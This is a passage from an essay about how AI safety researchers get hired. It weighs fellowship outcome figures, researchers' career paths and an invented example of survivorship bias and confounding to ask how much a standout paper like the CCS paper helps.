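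MATS says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, but this figure does not show how many work at the large AI companies. A 2025 MATS survey seems to show this, but its numbers are hard to believe because it places between 50% and 100% of respondents from each cohort at such companies and also nearly all respondents at AI safety organisations. The survey also drew mainly on engaged and successful alumni. Its answers about what helped them are more useful. Of 123 respondents, 32 credited better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor.

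After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked mentors what 56 of the fellows could achieve. The mentors thought 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference, but only 41% could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI lab. So they thought at least 36% of the fellows could write such a paper but couldn't get such a job. These were predictions, but the mentors had supervised the fellows.

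In the 2024 MATS alumni survey, 54% of the 72 respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave more details, 64% had accepted an offer. The survey covered many kinds of jobs, and fewer than half of the alumni replied, so the true rate may well be lower.

The Anthropic Fellows Program comes closer to a direct route into a lab. Fellows work full-time for four months under the company's researchers and aim to produce a public result, such as a paper. Applicants need strong Python programming but not a PhD, previous machine learning experience or published papers, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). Anthropic used to say that over 40% of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer. In a later listing, for 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 25–50%, and Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850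 a Week* gives the same range.

That is a high rate, but it applies only to people already admitted to the fellowship. Anthropic's listings do not give the number of applicants, so outsiders cannot work out an applicant's chance of getting a job. Anthropic also says that over 80% of the fellows in one earlier cohort produced papers, well above the top of the range for job offers. The fellows who got offers had also spent four months working with the people who would be hiring them, who saw more than the paper.

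Fellowships now produce a large amount of the public work that employers see from newcomers. MATS alone reports more than 215 publications in four years. Nobody seems to have counted the papers, posts and code that applicants produce on their own, so it is unknown whether fellowships produce most of this work.

### Whether AI help makes a paper weaker evidence

Burns and his co-authors wrote the CCS paper before AI agents could run experiments and write much of the code. An applicant who publishes a similar paper in 2026 may have had a lot of help from a model, and employers cannot easily tell how much. They have said little publicly about whether this makes them trust papers less, but some have changed how they test applicants.

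Google DeepMind's safety team wants to know how productive candidates will be with coding agents, so it allows them in all its engineering interviews and expects most candidates who choose not to use them to fail. MATS is more cautious in some of its tests. One measures research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and plan how to answer them. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* lists a separate result, "Cheated", for applicants flagged for misusing AI tools. MATS's selection process also tended to penalise applications with more AI-written text, although it had no explicit rule about this and MATS's own analysis recommends adding one.

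The employers Teichman interviewed expect AI to raise hiring standards. Experienced engineers get more out of coding agents because they notice when the code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it and build something others must later rewrite. These employers expect that within two to five years they will need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people who can choose good questions and check the answers. If they are right, a competent paper on a routine question will count for less than it did in 2022. A good choice of problem, one of the CCS paper's main strengths, should keep more of its value, though a hirer may want to hear the author defend that choice in person.

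Several employers told Teichman that even a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell whether someone can do research independently or does well only under close supervision. Others would prefer a four-week work trial, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

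## How other researchers were hired

The CCS paper had two lead authors, Burns and Haotian Ye, and only Burns went to work on AI safety. Burns marks Ye as an equal contributor on his website, so an employer who judged them by the paper alone should have rated them about equally. Ye is the closest comparison with Burns because the other two authors, Klein and Steinhardt, already ran research groups at Berkeley.

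Ye was an undergraduate at Peking University when he worked with Steinhardt as a visiting researcher. In early 2026 he described himself on his homepage as a third-year PhD student at Stanford, so he probably started there in 2023, the year Burns appeared at OpenAI. He studies how to make generative models more capable by training them further and by using computing power better when they generate answers. He has also interned at Google DeepMind and at NVIDIA, where he helped train video models on about 2,000 H100 chips. He does not present any of this work as safety research.

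Google Brain, then one of Google's AI labs, invited him to give a talk in May 2023, when alignment researchers were still enthusiastic about CCS. The talk was about a different paper, a theoretical one on why language models do better when they write out their reasoning.

Ye may never have wanted a safety job. He doesn't mention applying for one on his homepage, and a PhD is a normal next step after a bachelor's degree. He had excellent credentials, including seventh place in the 2017 Chinese Mathematical Olympiad, but he did not have Burns's earlier benchmark papers, fellowship from a funder concerned with AI risk, or public arguments about alignment. Ye's path shows that co-writing the paper did not automatically lead to a safety job, but it doesn't show that an employer would have turned him down.

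### The weak-to-strong team

Burns's colleagues at OpenAI offer a wider comparison. The weak-to-strong paper has ten primary authors, and five of them had reached the company by very different routes:

| Researcher | Doctorate | Public work before OpenAI | Earlier work at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collin Burns | Started, almost certainly not finished | CCS, MMLU, MATH | None known |
| Pavel Izmailov | Yes, in computer science | Prize-winning machine learning papers | Internships at Google and Amazon |
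| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Yes, after research in neuroscience | Online essays on alignment | None known |
| Bowen Baker | No, a master's degree | A 2017 conference paper on designing neural networks | None listed |
| Leo Gao | Not stated | The Pile, a large open dataset | Co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer research group |

Izmailov had the most conventional preparation. He lists an outstanding paper award from a leading machine learning conference in 2022. According to his profile on The Org, a directory of company staff, he did research internships at Google in 2020, 2021 and 2022 and joined OpenAI in June 2023. He had also worked on a problem close to the new team's. Burns and Izmailov cite a 2023 paper he co-wrote on stopping classifiers from relying on misleading patterns in their training data. OpenAI could have wanted him for that research, his prize, his degree or his internships,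 and an outsider cannot tell which mattered most.

Kirchner wrote about alignment online while he was a PhD student in computational neuroscience at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt. *Neuroscience, AI & OpenAI*, a Max Planck PhDnet podcast episode from when he was on OpenAI's alignment team, covers how he applied to the company. His essays would have shown an employer that he had thought about alignment, which his field of study could not show.

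Baker is a better example than Burns of someone who got a research job without starting a doctorate. Baker says his highest degree is a master's from MIT, where he developed a program that learned by trial and error to design neural networks. He published the work at a major conference in 2017, and his thesis won a departmental prize. He then interned on OpenAI's robotics team, and the company later hired him as a full-time research scientist. The paper may have helped him get the internship, but his colleagues had already worked with him when OpenAI offered him the permanent job.

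Baker's first job at OpenAI also had nothing to do with safety. Quanta Magazine interviewed him in 2019 as one of three OpenAI researchers behind a project in which AI agents learned to play hide-and-seek. By the time he worked on weak-to-strong generalization, the company had known him for years.

The other five primary authors are Leopold Aschenbrenner, Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet, Manas Joglekar and Jeff Wu, and their histories could change the account of how the team was hired. Wu, like Baker, already worked at OpenAI, and was second author of its 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions. Aschenbrenner's comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posted as leopold, suggest that he had helped run a grant-making programme. So the team was partly made up of people OpenAI already employed, and a new public result was not the usual way to join it.

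### Leo Gao and EleutherAI

Gao may be a clearer example than Burns of someone whose public work led to an alignment job. In July 2020 he founded EleutherAI with Connor Leahy and Sid Black. EleutherAI says it began as a chat server for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, in the open. Gao led the development of the Pile, a collection of text for training such models, which the group released at the end of 2020. The group released its own models, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, the following year, when very few large language models were public.

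In its history of the period, EleutherAI says that Gao joined OpenAI around the first half of 2022 "to continue his work on his alignment research agenda". He seems to have arrived with a research programme of his own, much as Burns did a year later. EleutherAI doesn't say why OpenAI chose him or whether he had a doctorate.

Even if he had no doctorate, his case would be better evidence that a substantial body of public work can get someone a job than that a single result can. OpenAI had much more to judge him by than one good paper from a stranger would provide. It could examine a dataset that other people had used to train models, and it could see something of how he worked because EleutherAI ran its projects in public.

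Employers also wanted EleutherAI's members for this experience. Ben Wang left for OpenAI to do language model research. Stability AI, a company that builds image generators, hired most of the members who had worked on generating images from text. Leahy founded an alignment company, Conjecture, which some of the group's other alignment researchers joined. Stella Biderman, who later reorganised EleutherAI as a non-profit research institute, had offers from language model companies but thought it would be wrong to stop working on open-source AI. She had concluded that the group could not easily keep volunteers once it had taught them skills "that pay hundreds of thousands of dollars per year".

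However, many of these jobs were not in safety, and EleutherAI was describing leaders who left. It does not say how many less prominent volunteers applied to the same companies and were rejected.

### Andy Jones and the board-game paper

Andy Jones, the Anthropic engineer who wrote the 2021 appeal for applicants, had earlier published a paper that could be the center of a similar story. Kaplan (2025) described it to start-up founders in *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*. Researchers already knew that language models improved predictably as they grew. Jones wanted to know whether the same was true of reinforcement-learning systems like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

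AlphaGo was far too expensive for one person to study, so Jones used Hex, a simpler board game. He trained models of different strengths and rated them on the Elo scale, which chess players use to predict how likely one player is to beat another. The ratings followed remarkably straight lines as he increased the computing power. Kaplan said Jones did this on his own, with "maybe a single GPU" (the chip researchers usually use to train neural networks).

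The work shared a strength with the CCS paper, since both turned a question about large systems into an experiment that needed few resources. The timing also suggests that the work may have helped Jones get hired, since Kaplan dated it to about four years before his June 2025 talk, and Jones was at Anthropic by the end of 2021. Kaplan, a co-founder of the company, had studied the same kind of trend in language models, so he was well placed to see the paper's value.

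But neither man has credited the paper with getting Jones the job. Kaplan thought the trend had gone "unnoticed" and researchers had been slow to focus on it, so the paper is unlikely to have made Jones famous. Jones lists it on his website with other independent work, including a guide to debugging reinforcement learning programs, an essay arguing that AI systems might soon get much larger, and several small software tools. At Anthropic he built much of the company's early infrastructure for reinforcement learning. The debugging guide and the tools were at least as relevant to that job as the paper.

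Jones also surveyed the backgrounds of Anthropic's technical staff when there were 24 of them. Twelve had doctorates: nine in physics, two in philosophy and one in biology. Nobody had a doctorate in machine learning, although the company had hired two people with one by the time he reported the figures. One employee's qualification was a GED, an American high school equivalency certificate. Jones considered Anthropic unusual and did not expect its figures to apply widely.

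The survey is good evidence that an early AI lab did not require a doctorate. It does not show what the 12 people without doctorates had instead, which could have been public results, experience at other companies or friends among the founders. Kaplan, a theoretical physicist, met many of Anthropic's future founders during his academic career. He told his audience that he had been "very lucky to know the right people".

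### The people who are missing

Gao, Jones and Burns are well known partly because they got the jobs, so judging this route only by them would be survivorship bias. That bias is hard to avoid because labs do not publish the names of people they reject, and rejected researchers have little reason to publicize the rejection. Marius Hobbhahn is a rare exception who wrote openly about getting no offers in 2022. However, he is no closer a match for Burns than Ye is, because he was known for blog posts rather than a celebrated paper.

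A better test would start with a group of researchers and count how many got jobs. The mentoring record of Neel Nanda, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, comes close to this. In an introduction to an interview with him, Wiblin reports that Nanda has mentored 50 junior researchers and that seven of them (14%) now work at major AI companies. These 50 had already persuaded a prominent researcher to supervise them, so the rate for everyone who publishes a safety paper may well be lower. But some of the other 43 may still be studying or may have preferred other work, so it would be wrong to count them as rejected, and the same is true of Ye. Nanda attributes his own success mostly to luck, though he says he tried to give himself more chances to get lucky.

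A second problem is confounding, where something else makes people more likely both to publish a standout paper and to get a job. Vladimir Feinberg, who leads the early training of Google's Gemini models, described a likely example in a blog post quoted by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle. He wrote that some elite students always stand out by publishing at top conferences and competing in mathematics or programming, and that friends or older classmates have already given them a way into the labs. Most of that description fits Burns. The paper may persuade a lab to hire such a student, but so may the ability and connections that helped the student write it.

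### An invented example

The following invented numbers show how much confounding can matter. Suppose 1,000 people apply for research jobs and 50 of them have written a standout paper. "Strong record" means good credentials and publications from before that paper.

| Applicants | Hired, with a standout paper | Hired, without one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 of 50 (40%) | 95 of 950 (10%) | 30 points |
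| Strong record | 18 of 40 (45%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 5 points |
| No strong record | 2 of 10 (20%) | 55 of 850 (6.5%) | 13.5 points |

When everyone is counted, people with a standout paper are four times as likely to get a job as people without one, so the paper seems to make a huge difference. Someone who met only the 20 successful authors would overestimate the chances of getting a job this way, because they would miss the 30 who failed, which is survivorship bias. They would also miss the 95 people who got jobs without such a paper.

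Most of that 30-point gap comes from differences in the applicants' records. Four-fifths of the authors had strong records, compared with about a tenth of the other applicants, and employers hired people with strong records at a high rate whether or not they had written a paper. The gap shrinks to 5 points among people with strong records and 13.5 points among the rest.

The same figures give an estimate of how many jobs the papers accounted for. If employers had hired the 50 authors at the same rates as people with similar records but no standout paper, the expected number of hires would have been:

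*(40 × 40%) + (10 × 6.5%) ≈ 16.6*

They hired 20 people. So the papers would account for three or four of the 20 jobs, and the other authors would probably have found a job without the papers.

The paper appears to help people with weak credentials most, and many who hope to follow Burns are in that group. But that estimate rests on two hires. If one of them had failed the interview, the group's hiring rate would have fallen from 20% to 10%, and the gap from 13.5 points to 3.5. Burns had a strong record, and for people like him the invented paper adds only 5 points.

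Sorting people by their records does not remove all confounding. Within each group, the authors might still have better connections or want the job more than the others. Sorting can also hide a real effect if the record includes something that resulted from the paper, such as a fellowship its author won because of it. The example therefore counts only what came before the paper. Burns's fellowship and benchmark papers would count, since he had them before CCS.

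Doing this calculation properly would require the labs' own records of who applied, covering many applicants. Gao once calculated that he would have to survey about 400 people in each of two years to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point rise in the share who knew the term AGI (artificial general intelligence). Comparing hiring rates takes samples of similar size, but OpenAI's whole superalignment team had about 20 people when Leike described it in 2023.
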